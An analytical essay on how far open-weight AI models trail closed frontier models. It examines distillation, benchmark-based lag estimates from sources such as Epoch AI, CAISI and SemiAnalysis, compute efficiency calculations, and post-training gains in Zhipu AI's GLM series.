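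In September, Anthropic accused Moonshot of secretly passing almost 300,000 of its own users' requests to Claude and using the answers to train Kimi, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, which relays a Bloomberg story. Anthropic made similar claims about DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If true, these claims are further evidence of copying, but 300,000 requests is far fewer than the 3.4 million in the February accusation.

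### What the student still has to do

Lambert expects distillation to help most when a laboratory enters a field where it has little experience. For instance, American models are far ahead on CritPt, a test of difficult physics problems. A few good solutions from one of them could give a trailing model its first successes, after which it can improve by practice. Lambert puts the benefit at a few months in a specific field. Trailing models have much less left to copy in mathematics and ordinary programming, where many models are already good.

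Practice means reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute in this kind of training, and another model can't do it for the student. Reinforcement learning raised the AIME score of one intermediate version of R1, which DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on a few thousand examples, from 59 percent to 74 percent. The laboratory also needs problems that are hard enough and automatic checks that the model can't cheat. Millidge regards these as the real bottleneck.

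He goes further and argues that Chinese progress would not slow much if distillation stopped. R1-Zero learned to reason without any examples from a teacher model, and a laboratory can also start by having its model try each problem many times and fine-tuning it on the successes, which is less efficient but works. However, in its paper DeepSeek credits part of the result to the large amount of worked reasoning in the pre-training data, and admits that some text in that data came from OpenAI's models. R1-Zero therefore shows that a laboratory can do without deliberate distillation, but not what would happen if the web contained no text from frontier models.

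A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Researchers who build public sets of reasoning traces have repeatedly tried stronger teachers in place of older ones, and the students often failed to improve. One of the best sets still comes from QwQ-32B, an old and fairly small model, and nobody knows quite why. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that the original form of distillation produces a better student than ordinary pre-training under some conditions and a worse one under others.

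### Withholding the teacher

A frontier developer can reduce what others learn from its models. The mildest step is to hide the reasoning and show only the answer, as Google did with Gemini after initially showing both. Anthropic has tightened checks on new accounts, shares information about suspicious use with other companies, and is working on changes that would make Claude's outputs less useful for training without making them worse for customers.

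The strongest step is to release the best model only to selected customers, or to nobody. Brand sees this happening already in Anthropic's decision to restrict its Mythos model because of its cybersecurity abilities. Keeping a model private for six months means outsiders start distilling it six months later, but the developer also gives up six months of sales. Lambert doubts that any leading laboratory will stop selling access to its models through an API (the interface that lets customers' software use them), because too much of the business depends on those sales.

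Even a complete ban might do limited damage. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent laboratories most. Large companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have valuable data of their own, and China has plenty of experts who could write training examples if there were demand.

Open-weight models are another way around the loss, and a legal one. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. If Kimi had learned from Claude, some of what it learned may have reached Inkling this way. Withholding a new model protects its new abilities but doesn't remove the abilities that open models already have.

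### Overtaking the teacher

Gudibande and colleagues thought that the teacher's ability was roughly an upper limit on the student's. That is probably right for simple imitation, so a developer gains less from distillation as its model approaches the teacher, and little once the two are level. By contrast, a developer can keep using an improvement in algorithms after it has taken the lead.

The limit isn't strict, though. If a teacher solves a problem in one attempt out of three, the developer can discard the two failures and train the student only on the success. The developer can also combine teachers that are good at different things. Lambert gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which was for a time better than the larger Opus. He thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from Opus. He says a Chinese model could pass the American frontier in the same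 way, but considers it unlikely.

Anthropic could do this because it had unrestricted access to both models. An outside laboratory trying to surpass its teacher would depend mostly on its own reinforcement learning and research, where the frontier developer's larger supply of compute is an advantage again. Distillation can still help the outside laboratory indirectly. Ho notes that a laboratory that has caught up cheaply is better placed to overtake, because it then needs a new invention of its own to close only a much smaller gap.

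## Measuring how far open models trail closed ones

Researchers can use the test scores and release dates of hundreds of AI models to check whether trailing developers have been catching up. Most compare open-weight models with closed ones. This comparison shows how capable a model a team can download and adapt, but it only approximates the gap between trailing and frontier developers, because some trailing developers also keep their models closed.

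### One model, five answers

The time lag is the number of days between when a closed model first reached a given score and when an open-weight model first did. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. If R1 was the first open-weight model to match o1-preview, the lag is 130 days.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives the same figure for R1. He measures the time between the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as the open model and the day the open model's weights became public. He uses scores from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

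Researchers have reached very different estimates of how far Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released on 23 July 2024, trailed closed models. In a 2024 study reported by TIME, Epoch AI found that Llama matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4's release. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a 2025 analysis, used WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and put the delay at more than a year. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI, in a later study, matched Llama with other closed models.

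| Comparison | Closed model that Llama 3.1 405B matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | GPT-3.5 Turbo | about 17 months, counted from March 2023 |
| Epoch AI's 2024 study, in TIME | first version of GPT-4 | about 16 months |
| WeirdML | GPT-4 | more than a year |
| Raschka | probably GPT-4o, judging by the date | 71 days |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time | none |

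The 16 months and the 71 days can both be right. Epoch AI's 2024 figure is how long Llama took to match GPT-4, while Raschka's is the age of the closed model that Llama had just equalled. Llama was better than the first GPT-4, so its release passed several levels that closed models had already reached, the oldest 16 months earlier and the newest 71 days earlier. Raschka counts only the newest, so his lags are shorter than those of anyone who averages over all the levels a model passes.

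WeirdML's figure is a little shorter than 16 months because the first GPT-4 version that could handle enough text to take the test came out in June 2023, three months after the original release.

Epoch AI's finding of no lag depends on counting models as level when their scores don't differ by a statistically significant margin. On its October 2025 list, Llama scored 128.05, GPT-4o 128.42 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130.00. Neither of Llama's gaps was significant, so Epoch AI rated it level with the frontier until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. By the same rule, Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, even though it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126.

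SemiAnalysis disagrees with the others about how good Llama was. On its four tests, which cover school mathematics, short programs, trivia and general knowledge, Llama scored 86, compared with 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 95.5 for GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis treats Llama as finally having caught up with GPT-3.5, rather than having nearly reached GPT-4o.

### Looking backward and forward

All these lags are backward-looking, in that they show how far back one has to go to find a closed model as good as an open one. A regulator would usually prefer the forward-looking lag, which is how long open developers will take to match today's best closed model, but nobody can measure that yet. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models on Raschka's scale with 368 points, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open ones with 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 337 some 93 days earlier. This backward-looking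 lag doesn't show how long open developers will take to gain the remaining 31 points.

Researchers can calculate forward-looking lags for older closed models, but the average for recent ones is too low because it leaves out levels that open models haven't matched yet. Suppose open developers match half of all frontier levels after 4 months and the other half after 12, for an average lag of 8 months. Of the levels that closed models reached 6 months ago, open developers have so far matched only the half that takes 4 months, so the measured average is 4. A chart of these averages would show the lag halving even though the true lag hadn't changed.

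A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks avoids this by assigning each gap to the date when an open model closed it. With this method, a strong open release can raise the average lag, because it may close gaps that had existed for most of a year as well as recent ones.

The lag also grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December because 29 more days had passed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December and 177 days behind two days later.

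This matters when comparing studies. If a new leading open model appeared every 90 days, always 64 days behind closed models at release, the lag would climb from 64 to 154 days between releases and average 109 days, or 3.6 months. Two studies of the same record could therefore report a lag of "two months at release" and "nearly four months on average".

### Estimates from 2024 to 2026

The most useful check on the companies' own claims is testing by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in April and judged it about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that Zhipu AI's new model performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

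Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's measurements of task length and found that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which collects its research on the subject, also gives lags for particular skills, including 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity and about 7 months on a test of understanding photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

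| Source and date | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024, in TIME | best open and closed models compared | about a year |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI, averaged over score levels; near-ties count as caught up | 3.5 months, 7 points |
| 17 benchmarks, 2026 | dates when models first passed fixed scores | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks | about 8 months |
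| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI, averaged over days since January; near-ties count | 4 months, 8 points |
| yaroslavvb, 2026 | GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on nine benchmarks | about 6 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | trends fitted to METR's task lengths | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |

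Most of the apparent fall in the lag between 2024 and 2025, from a year to three or four months in the table, comes from the change of method. The 3.5-month figure is an average over January 2023 to October 2025, which includes the period of the 2024 study.

The differences between estimates are also partly systematic. On the Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb found DeepSeek V4 Pro only 2.2 months behind, the smallest lag in that record, while CAISI put the same model 8 months behind. For GLM-5.2, yaroslavvb's estimate was 3.4 months and CAISI's was 6.

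Mozilla's fit shows what such a lag could mean in practice. It has the task length of closed models doubling every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months corresponds to

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, can complete tasks of about 12 hours half the time. Mozilla's fit implies that an open model of the same date would manage tasks of about 7 hours. The fit also shows open models improving faster, with the length of tasks they can complete doubling every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This is a weak basis for a forecast, because Mozilla campaigns for open-source software and calls its calculation a simplified reproduction of METR's method.

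### Why 8 points and 4 months do not convert

Epoch AI reported an 8-point ECI gap in May 2026. At the frontier's recent pace of about 15 points a year, that gap would correspond to a lag of 6.4 months, not 4.

The main reason is that Epoch AI used a more lenient comparison for the gap in months than for the gap in points. The gap in points is the difference between the best closed score and the best open score, averaged over every day from 1 January to 28 May. For the gap in months, Epoch AI took the best open model on each day and found when the frontier was last *not significantly better* than it.

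Epoch AI used resampling to decide whether an open model had caught up with an older frontier model. It drew benchmark results at random from its full collection, recalculated every model's score, and repeated the process many times. The open model counted as having caught up if it beat the frontier model in at least 5 percent of these recalculations.

Epoch AI also tried a strict rule that counts an open model as caught up only if it scores higher than the closed one. This raises the average lag from 4 months to 6. That is close to 6.4 months, which leaves little difference for the frontier's jumps at each new release to explain.

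Kimi K2.6 shows how much the choice of rule can change the measured lag. Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released 153 days earlier, scored 153.5, so K2.6 was at least 5 months behind under the strict rule. But Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for the two models overlap, at about 148 to 159 for K2.6 and 151 to 161 for Gemini 3 Pro. Under the lenient rule, K2.6 probably counts as Gemini 3 Pro's equal, and its lag is measured only from when a clearly better model appeared.

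The lenient rule favors open models when the data are unclear. Worse data make the estimated lag shorter, because fewer test results make it harder to show that any two models differ. Six months is therefore the better central estimate from Epoch AI's data, and four months is closer to a lower bound.

Epoch AI describes the 4-month lag as slightly longer than the 3 months it reported in October 2025, but the comparison is too uncertain to show that open models have fallen further behind. The October analysis averaged the lag over score levels, while the May analysis averaged it over days. The unrounded October figure was 3.5 months, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, which includes 4.

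### Tests that developers can train for

The choice of tests can change the measured lag even more than the choice of rule. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, open models were about twice as far behind on the eight private tests as on the nine public ones. Anyone can download a public test, and its questions sometimes end up in training data by accident. Developers can also deliberately train for the type of question a public test contains. SemiAnalysis describes how a company can build practice environments that closely resemble a benchmark and train its model in them.

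DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The percentages below, from CAISI's tests, show where the difference came from:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
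| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32 | 46 | 71 |

V4 Pro is within 7 points of GPT-5.5 in the top three rows, which are all public tests, but trails by 33 to 39 points in the bottom three. Training for public tests may explain part of this difference, since PortBench is private and only a few outsiders may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 tasks. It may not explain all of it, because CTF-Archive-Diamond is public and DeepSeek just hadn't reported a result for it. V4 Pro may also be weaker at long or unfamiliar tasks than at exam questions.

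CAISI combines the tests with a method from educational research called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, then estimates each model's ability θ and each task's difficulty δ together. The probability of success depends on the difference between them:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On CAISI's published scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10. V4 Pro has 800 points, Opus 4.6 has 999 and GPT-5.5 has 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

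This result depends heavily on the weighting. CAISI weights five fields equally, so abstract reasoning and cybersecurity together make up 40 percent of V4 Pro's rating, even though each has only one current test. V4 Pro did badly on both. Giving more weight to mathematics would have brought it much closer to the frontier. CAISI says it committed to its list of tests in advance, which would make it harder for a US agency to favor tests on which American models do well.

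GLM-5.2 followed a similar pattern. Zhipu AI said the model's coding ability fell between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. When CAISI tested the models on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 percent. GLM-5.2 did no better on the benchmark than V4 Pro had two months earlier.

Private tests can favor closed models. OpenAI has had access to part of FrontierMath, and companies that test a closed model through its developer's service reveal the questions to that developer. If this raised closed models' scores, those models would seem to have reached each level earlier than they really did, and the lag would look longer than it is.

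Open models may also score too low because of how they are hosted. When people run private tests on open Chinese models, they often send the questions to an independent hosting company that promises not to keep them, and these companies sometimes make small mistakes in running a model. This can't explain CAISI's result for V4 Pro, because CAISI ran the model on chips it rented itself and first checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond.

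Small differences in setup still affect the comparison. CAISI used a prompt recommended by Zhipu AI for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. For its tests of ability, CAISI also switched off the closed models' outer safety filters, so it tested versions that ordinary customers can't use.

No benchmark fully represents real work. SemiAnalysis reports that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on its own set of tests, yet its staff still prefer Fable for everyday work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it. Mozilla cites GDPval-AA, in which expert graders compare pieces of professional work. Fable leads K3 there by 92 Elo rating points, which means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63 percent of the time. On two other agent tests that Mozilla lists, K3 was slightly behind a closed rival on one and ahead on the other.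 An estimate of the lag as a single number of months averages over these differences between tasks.

### Missing models and changing scales

Every study also depends on which models someone has tested, because missing open models lengthen the measured lag and missing closed models shorten it. In October 2025, Epoch AI didn't have enough results to score two recent open models, gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2, and warned that the current gap probably looked larger than it was. Its May 2026 list gave no score for DeepSeek V4 Pro, then five weeks old.

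Luck also affects the measured lag. The first model to pass a given score has often done slightly better than it would on a second attempt. If a benchmark's owner tests more closed models than open ones, closed models have more chances at a lucky score, which makes the lag look longer than it is.

The ECI scale changes between editions because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results come in, holding GPT-5 at 150 while other models' scores move. In October 2025, o3 was about 6 points behind GPT-5, and Epoch AI used these two models to illustrate its 7-point gap between open and closed models. By May 2026, recalculation had reduced the difference between them to 2.7 points. Readers therefore can't tell from a 7-point gap in one edition and an 8-point gap in the next whether open models have fallen further behind.

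Artificial Analysis replaces tests in its Intelligence Index from one version to the next, so Raschka used the company's separate Progress Index for comparisons over several years. SemiAnalysis uses a new set of tests for each period. This keeps the tests hard enough to distinguish between the models of the time, but results from different periods can't be compared.

### Models held back from release

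Public comparisons measure the lag from a closed model's release, but its developer had the capability earlier. SemiAnalysis says that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. Measured from the end of training, Llama's lag behind GPT-4 was almost two years instead of 16 months.

SemiAnalysis assumes that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5. Amazon released Ergo 175 days after Fable 5. If the assumption is correct and Mythos was already as good as Fable 5, Anthropic had reached Ergo's level about nine and a half months before Amazon released Ergo.

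A fair comparison would measure the lag from the end of training for both sides. Open developers also spend time on testing and preparation, though perhaps less of it. If frontier developers have begun to spend longer on safety testing than their open competitors, the lag between public releases will shrink even though the difference in ability hasn't changed. SemiAnalysis replies to this objection that such delays are not new, citing GPT-4. The reply is incomplete because SemiAnalysis measures the lag for that period from GPT-3.5 Turbo and gives no release delay for that model.

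Epoch AI notes that its estimate may understate the true gap because leading closed laboratories sometimes withhold their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. A withheld model immediately increases the real score gap. The backward-looking lag may not change until open models approach the withheld model's level, because the lag is measured from the older public model that first reached open models' current level.

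A pause in frontier training would also affect the measures at different times. Suppose the frontier gains 15 points a year, open models follow exactly four months behind, and frontier developers then stop training for three months. The score gap starts shrinking immediately and falls from 5 points to 1.25 by the end of the pause. The backward-looking lag stays at four months because open models are still passing levels that the frontier reached four months earlier. It falls to one month only when open models reach the level at which the frontier stopped.

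This example assumes that open developers keep up their pace by themselves. If they depend on distilling new frontier models, a pause would eventually slow them too, and the lag would shrink less.

If frontier developers keep training models but stop releasing them, the public score gap shrinks and open models appear to catch up. The true gap becomes visible when the developers release the withheld models. A short public lag while releases are delayed is therefore poor evidence that the true gap has narrowed.

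### Closing, widening or moving in cycles

Estimates disagree on whether the lag is shrinking, growing or holding steady. According to yaroslavvb, it peaked at 9.8 months when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and has since fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. In early 2026, Interconnects estimated that the gap was about six months and holding steady.

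The trend lines behind the first two claims start only a few weeks apart. DeepSeek released V3, an ordinary chat model, on 26 December 2024, and yaroslavvb paired it with Claude 3 Opus, which was almost ten months old. Less than four weeks later, DeepSeek released R1, which matched a reasoning model from September 2024. A trend line for the lag slopes down if it starts with V3 but is much more likely to slope up if it starts with R1.

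SemiAnalysis offers an explanation that fits both. In its account, a frontier laboratory finds a new way to improve models and jumps ahead. Other laboratories then work out what it did and catch up, until the next discovery opens the gap again. SemiAnalysis divides the record into three eras:

| Era | First frontier model | Open model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 months |
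| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |

Mozilla also observes that the gap resets with every release cycle, and the ECI gives this some support. Epoch AI measured an average gap of 8 points in the first five months of 2026, while Mozilla found a gap of only 5 points on 1 September, after K3 came out. If the gap does open and close in this way, that would help explain why published lags vary so widely.

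The cycle account is more convincing than SemiAnalysis's further claim that catching up takes half as long in each new era. That claim is based on three intervals, each measured with different tests. For the third era, SemiAnalysis also considered GPT-5.2, which did better than Opus 4.5 on its tests. GLM-5.2 took 6 months to surpass GPT-5.2. If the third interval is 6 months instead of 4.8, catch-up time still fell from the second era to the third, but by less than a third.

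The second interval is disputed as well. According to SemiAnalysis, the May 2025 version of R1 closed the gap that o1 had opened. But in the WeirdML analysis, no open model had caught up with o1 even 11 months after o1-preview came out. On the ECI as recalculated in 2026, o1 scores 142.8 and that version of R1 scores 142.2, so R1 would probably count as having caught up under Epoch AI's lenient rule but not under its strict one.

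Faster releases at the frontier may explain much of the apparent speed-up. SemiAnalysis reports that leading closed models came out every 213 days on average in the first era, 120 in the second and 51 in the third. Dividing the catch-up times by these intervals gives about 2.4, 2.1 and 2.9 frontier releases, or 3.7 in the third era if GPT-5.2 is the starting point. Open developers have caught up in fewer months but stayed two to four releases behind. Each release may now be a smaller step than in 2023, so the release count doesn't prove that the gap in ability has stayed the same.

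"Catching up" in this account also means matching the model that started the era, and better models usually exist by then. When the new version of R1 matched o1 in May 2025, OpenAI had already released o3.

Claims that the gap has closed usually follow a strong open release. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports one from Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who argued that K3 had overturned the conventional view that China was six to eight months behind. Artificial Analysis ranked K3 behind only the two newest American models. Raschka later put K3 95 days behind at release, which is less than six months but much more than the "couple of weeks" in the Chamber's headline.

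*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, by the AI company Doubleword, predicted that date by extending a trend line until open models drew level with the frontier. When Doubleword instead averaged the lag over separate test collections, the trend was almost flat at just under 5 months. Most of the improvement had come from coding, where the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while on most of the other tests it had grown moderately. On the predicted date, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on Raschka's chart.

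## Separating cheap enhancements from bigger training runs

A trailing developer can stay close to the frontier by enhancing its models cheaply or by training bigger ones, and the leading open-weight developers do both. A lag of four to six months is therefore weak evidence that cheap enhancements narrow the gap, unless we also know how much compute each side used. The best evidence comes from successive releases in which only the post-training changed.

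### What each side spends

Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If the two Chinese companies spent equal amounts, each spent less than a twentieth as much as Anthropic. However, the figures may cover different periods. For a related analysis, *R and D vs training compute*, Epoch AI had accounts for MiniMax only up to September 2025 and for Zhipu AI only up to June. If the tenfold figure uses the same accounts, it compares Anthropic's whole year with earlier periods, when the other two were probably spending less.

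Compute spending also includes the cost of serving customers. Interconnects points out that AI adoption started later in China, so Chinese labs can put more of their compute into training. The gap in training compute may therefore be smaller than the gap in spending.

For single models, Epoch AI puts the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 at 4 × 10²⁴ operations and that of OpenAI's o1 at 4 × 10²⁵. The first number is easy to check. About 37 billion of R1's parameters work on each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives

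6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

Epoch AI calls the number for o1 a speculative guess. It assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that post-training added little.

Much of the reason R1 took so little compute is that its base model, DeepSeek-V3, was efficient to train. V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on the more powerful H100. Josephson credits V3's design and its use of less precise arithmetic, both improvements to pre-training. The comparison with Llama also makes V3 look especially efficient, because Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token.

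The reported cost of a final training run leaves out the experiments that came before it. Mowshowitz attributes much of the excitement about R1 to people comparing the roughly $6 million cost of V3's final run with the entire budgets of American companies. A rumour put the cost of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking at a similar $4.6 million, but the company's founder, Yang Zhilin, said the number wasn't official, according to TMTPost's *China’s Moonshot AI Unveils Kimi K2 Thinking*.

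Meanwhile, open-weight developers have been training larger models. Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 had 355 billion parameters. The technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes a successor with 744 billion, of which 40 billion are active for each token, trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. That comes to about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, twice the pre-training compute of R1. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0 have 1.6 trillion parameters each, and MiniMax was developing a model with 2.7 trillion, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*. Parameter counts understate the growth in training compute, because training data per active parameter in open-weight models has also roughly tripled each year since 2022, according to Epoch AI.

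Smaller entrants also need large training runs. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a plan to train a 688-billion-parameter model for South Korea's sovereign AI project on 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days, or 860,000 chip-hours.

### Kimi K3 and the trend line

Early in 2026, Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to concentrate on research and efficiency, according to Fortune's *Moonshots Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable level territory* (2026). Moonshot has since moved to a larger model with K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, summarises the reason Moonshot's technical report gives for the change. Open developers had moved fast on reinforcement learning and inference but had hardly increased model size, and most were still at around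 a trillion parameters.

Mowshowitz thinks K3's size explains many of its gains, and says a preliminary, unofficial ECI score puts the model exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), gives one such estimate of 155.5, with a 90 percent interval from 153.9 to 158.2. At Moonshot's recent pace of about 14 points a year, that interval covers almost four months of progress, so it is too wide to place K3 exactly on the line.

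If K3 is on the trend line, Moonshot needed a model 1.75 times the size of V4 Pro to keep up the old pace, which suggests that cheap enhancements were not enough. But the trend line already includes earlier increases in size, and K3 also has a better design. Its Attention Residuals, for example, let each layer of the model draw selectively on the layers before it. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that in Moonshot's experiments, a model with this feature matched a standard one while using 20 percent less training compute, a 1.25-fold gain in efficiency. Moonshot claims 2.5 times more intelligence per unit of compute for the whole architecture, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), and these gains come from pre-training.

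### A back-calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that the frontier developer has ten times as much compute as a trailing developer, and that effective compute grows 15-fold a year for both. If both used their compute equally well, the trailing developer would be about 10 months behind, as in the earlier example with 14-fold growth. It would have to make up that gap by means other than compute.

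Now suppose the measured lag is only 4 months. Effective compute grows by a factor of 15^(1/3), or about 2.5, in that time. The trailing developer has a tenth of the compute but performs as if it had 1/2.5 of it, so its relative efficiency advantage is

10 ÷ 15^(1/3) ≈ 4

The result is sensitive to both inputs:

| Compute ratio | 4-month lag | 6-month lag | 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
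| 10 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 8.1 | 5.2 | 3.3 |

A value below 1 means the trailing developer uses its compute less well than the frontier developer. The published lags and a plausible range of compute ratios are therefore consistent with anything from a large advantage to a handicap for the trailing developer.

A second estimate comes from comparing R1 and o1. The two models performed about equally and were roughly four months apart, so the tenfold ratio between them needs adjusting only for ordinary algorithmic progress over those months. At 2.8-fold a year, that progress is a factor of 1.4, and dividing by that leaves an advantage of about 7. This estimate is no more reliable than the guess about o1's compute.

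A factor of 4 could mean that trailing developers gain four times as much from cheap enhancements as frontier developers do, but it has several other possible explanations.

Distillation alone could be enough, if Ho is right that it saves several times the compute. Tuning to benchmarks would shorten the measured lag without any real gain in efficiency. scaling01's figures for K3 show how much this could matter. K3 was about 1.5 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which heavily weights agent tasks and short coding problems, but 6 months behind according to the ECI trend lines. With a compute ratio of 10, the first lag implies an advantage of 7 and the second implies 2.5.

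A developer can also raise scores by using more compute for each answer. Mowshowitz notes that K3's published results all use maximum effort and typically far more tokens than Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol use in similar tests. The comparison is more mixed on Zhipu AI's own coding test, where GLM-5.3 wrote about 75,000 tokens per task, compared with 57,000 for Claude Fable 5 and 120,000 for Claude Opus 4.8. Prices alone can't show how much compute a model uses per answer, because they include the developer's profit margin.

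Release delays also affect the measured lag. Lambert thinks Zhipu AI releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), he calls this probably the largest reason Chinese laboratories appear to stay at the frontier. If the difference in delay is two months, the true lag in the example is 6 months and the advantage falls from 4.1 to 2.6.

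Finally, the models that people compare may differ in training compute by well under a factor of ten. scaling01 repeats estimates that GPT-5.6 has close to 3 trillion parameters, about the same as K3, and that the Opus models are smaller. These are guesses, and parameter counts don't determine training compute. But if the true ratio were 2.5, a 4-month lag would require no efficiency advantage. The largest unreleased models could still be much bigger, and Anthropic's Mythos is rumoured to have 10 trillion parameters.

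The calculation also mismatches two figures. It uses the lag of whichever trailing laboratory has the best model at the time, but the tenfold compute figure is for MiniMax and Zhipu AI. When several laboratories take different risks, the best result will look unusually efficient partly because of luck. Ho's own explanation is simpler. He weakly guesses that the capability gap has stayed about the same because the overall compute gap hasn't changed much.

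### Releases with the same base model

The effect of post-training is easiest to see when a developer improves a model without pre-training a new one. Zhipu AI's GLM series contains two such cases.

GLM-5 scored 50 on the Artificial Analysis index, up from 42 for GLM-4.7, but Zhipu AI had trained a new base model and changed the post-training too, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of post-training. GLM-5.2 doesn't isolate it either. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* describes changes to how the model processes long texts, and SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* dates one of these changes to mid-training, the stage between pre-training and post-training.

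GLM-5.1 probably qualifies. Zhipu AI published no technical report for it, and *GLM 5.1 Aims for Long-Running Tasks* says only that it "appears" to follow GLM-5's pre-training. GLM-5.3 is a clearer case. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that it has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". The scores below are Zhipu AI's own, from that card and the one for *GLM-5.1*:

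| Releases | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 to GLM-5.1 | AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 95.4 | 95.3 |
| | GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 86.0 | 86.2 |
| | SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 55.1 | 58.4 |
| | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 56.2 | 63.5 |
| | CyberGym (finding vulnerabilities) | 48.3 | 68.7 |
| GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 54.7 | 62.5 |
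| | DeepSWE (software engineering) | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| | CyberGym | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| | ExploitBench (attacking software) | 24.4 | 54.4 |

Post-training improved GLM-5.1's scores on the agent tasks it targeted but left its scores on exam questions unchanged. The model had almost no room to improve on AIME, but it did have room on GPQA, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.3. Its score on the independent index rose only from 50 to 51.

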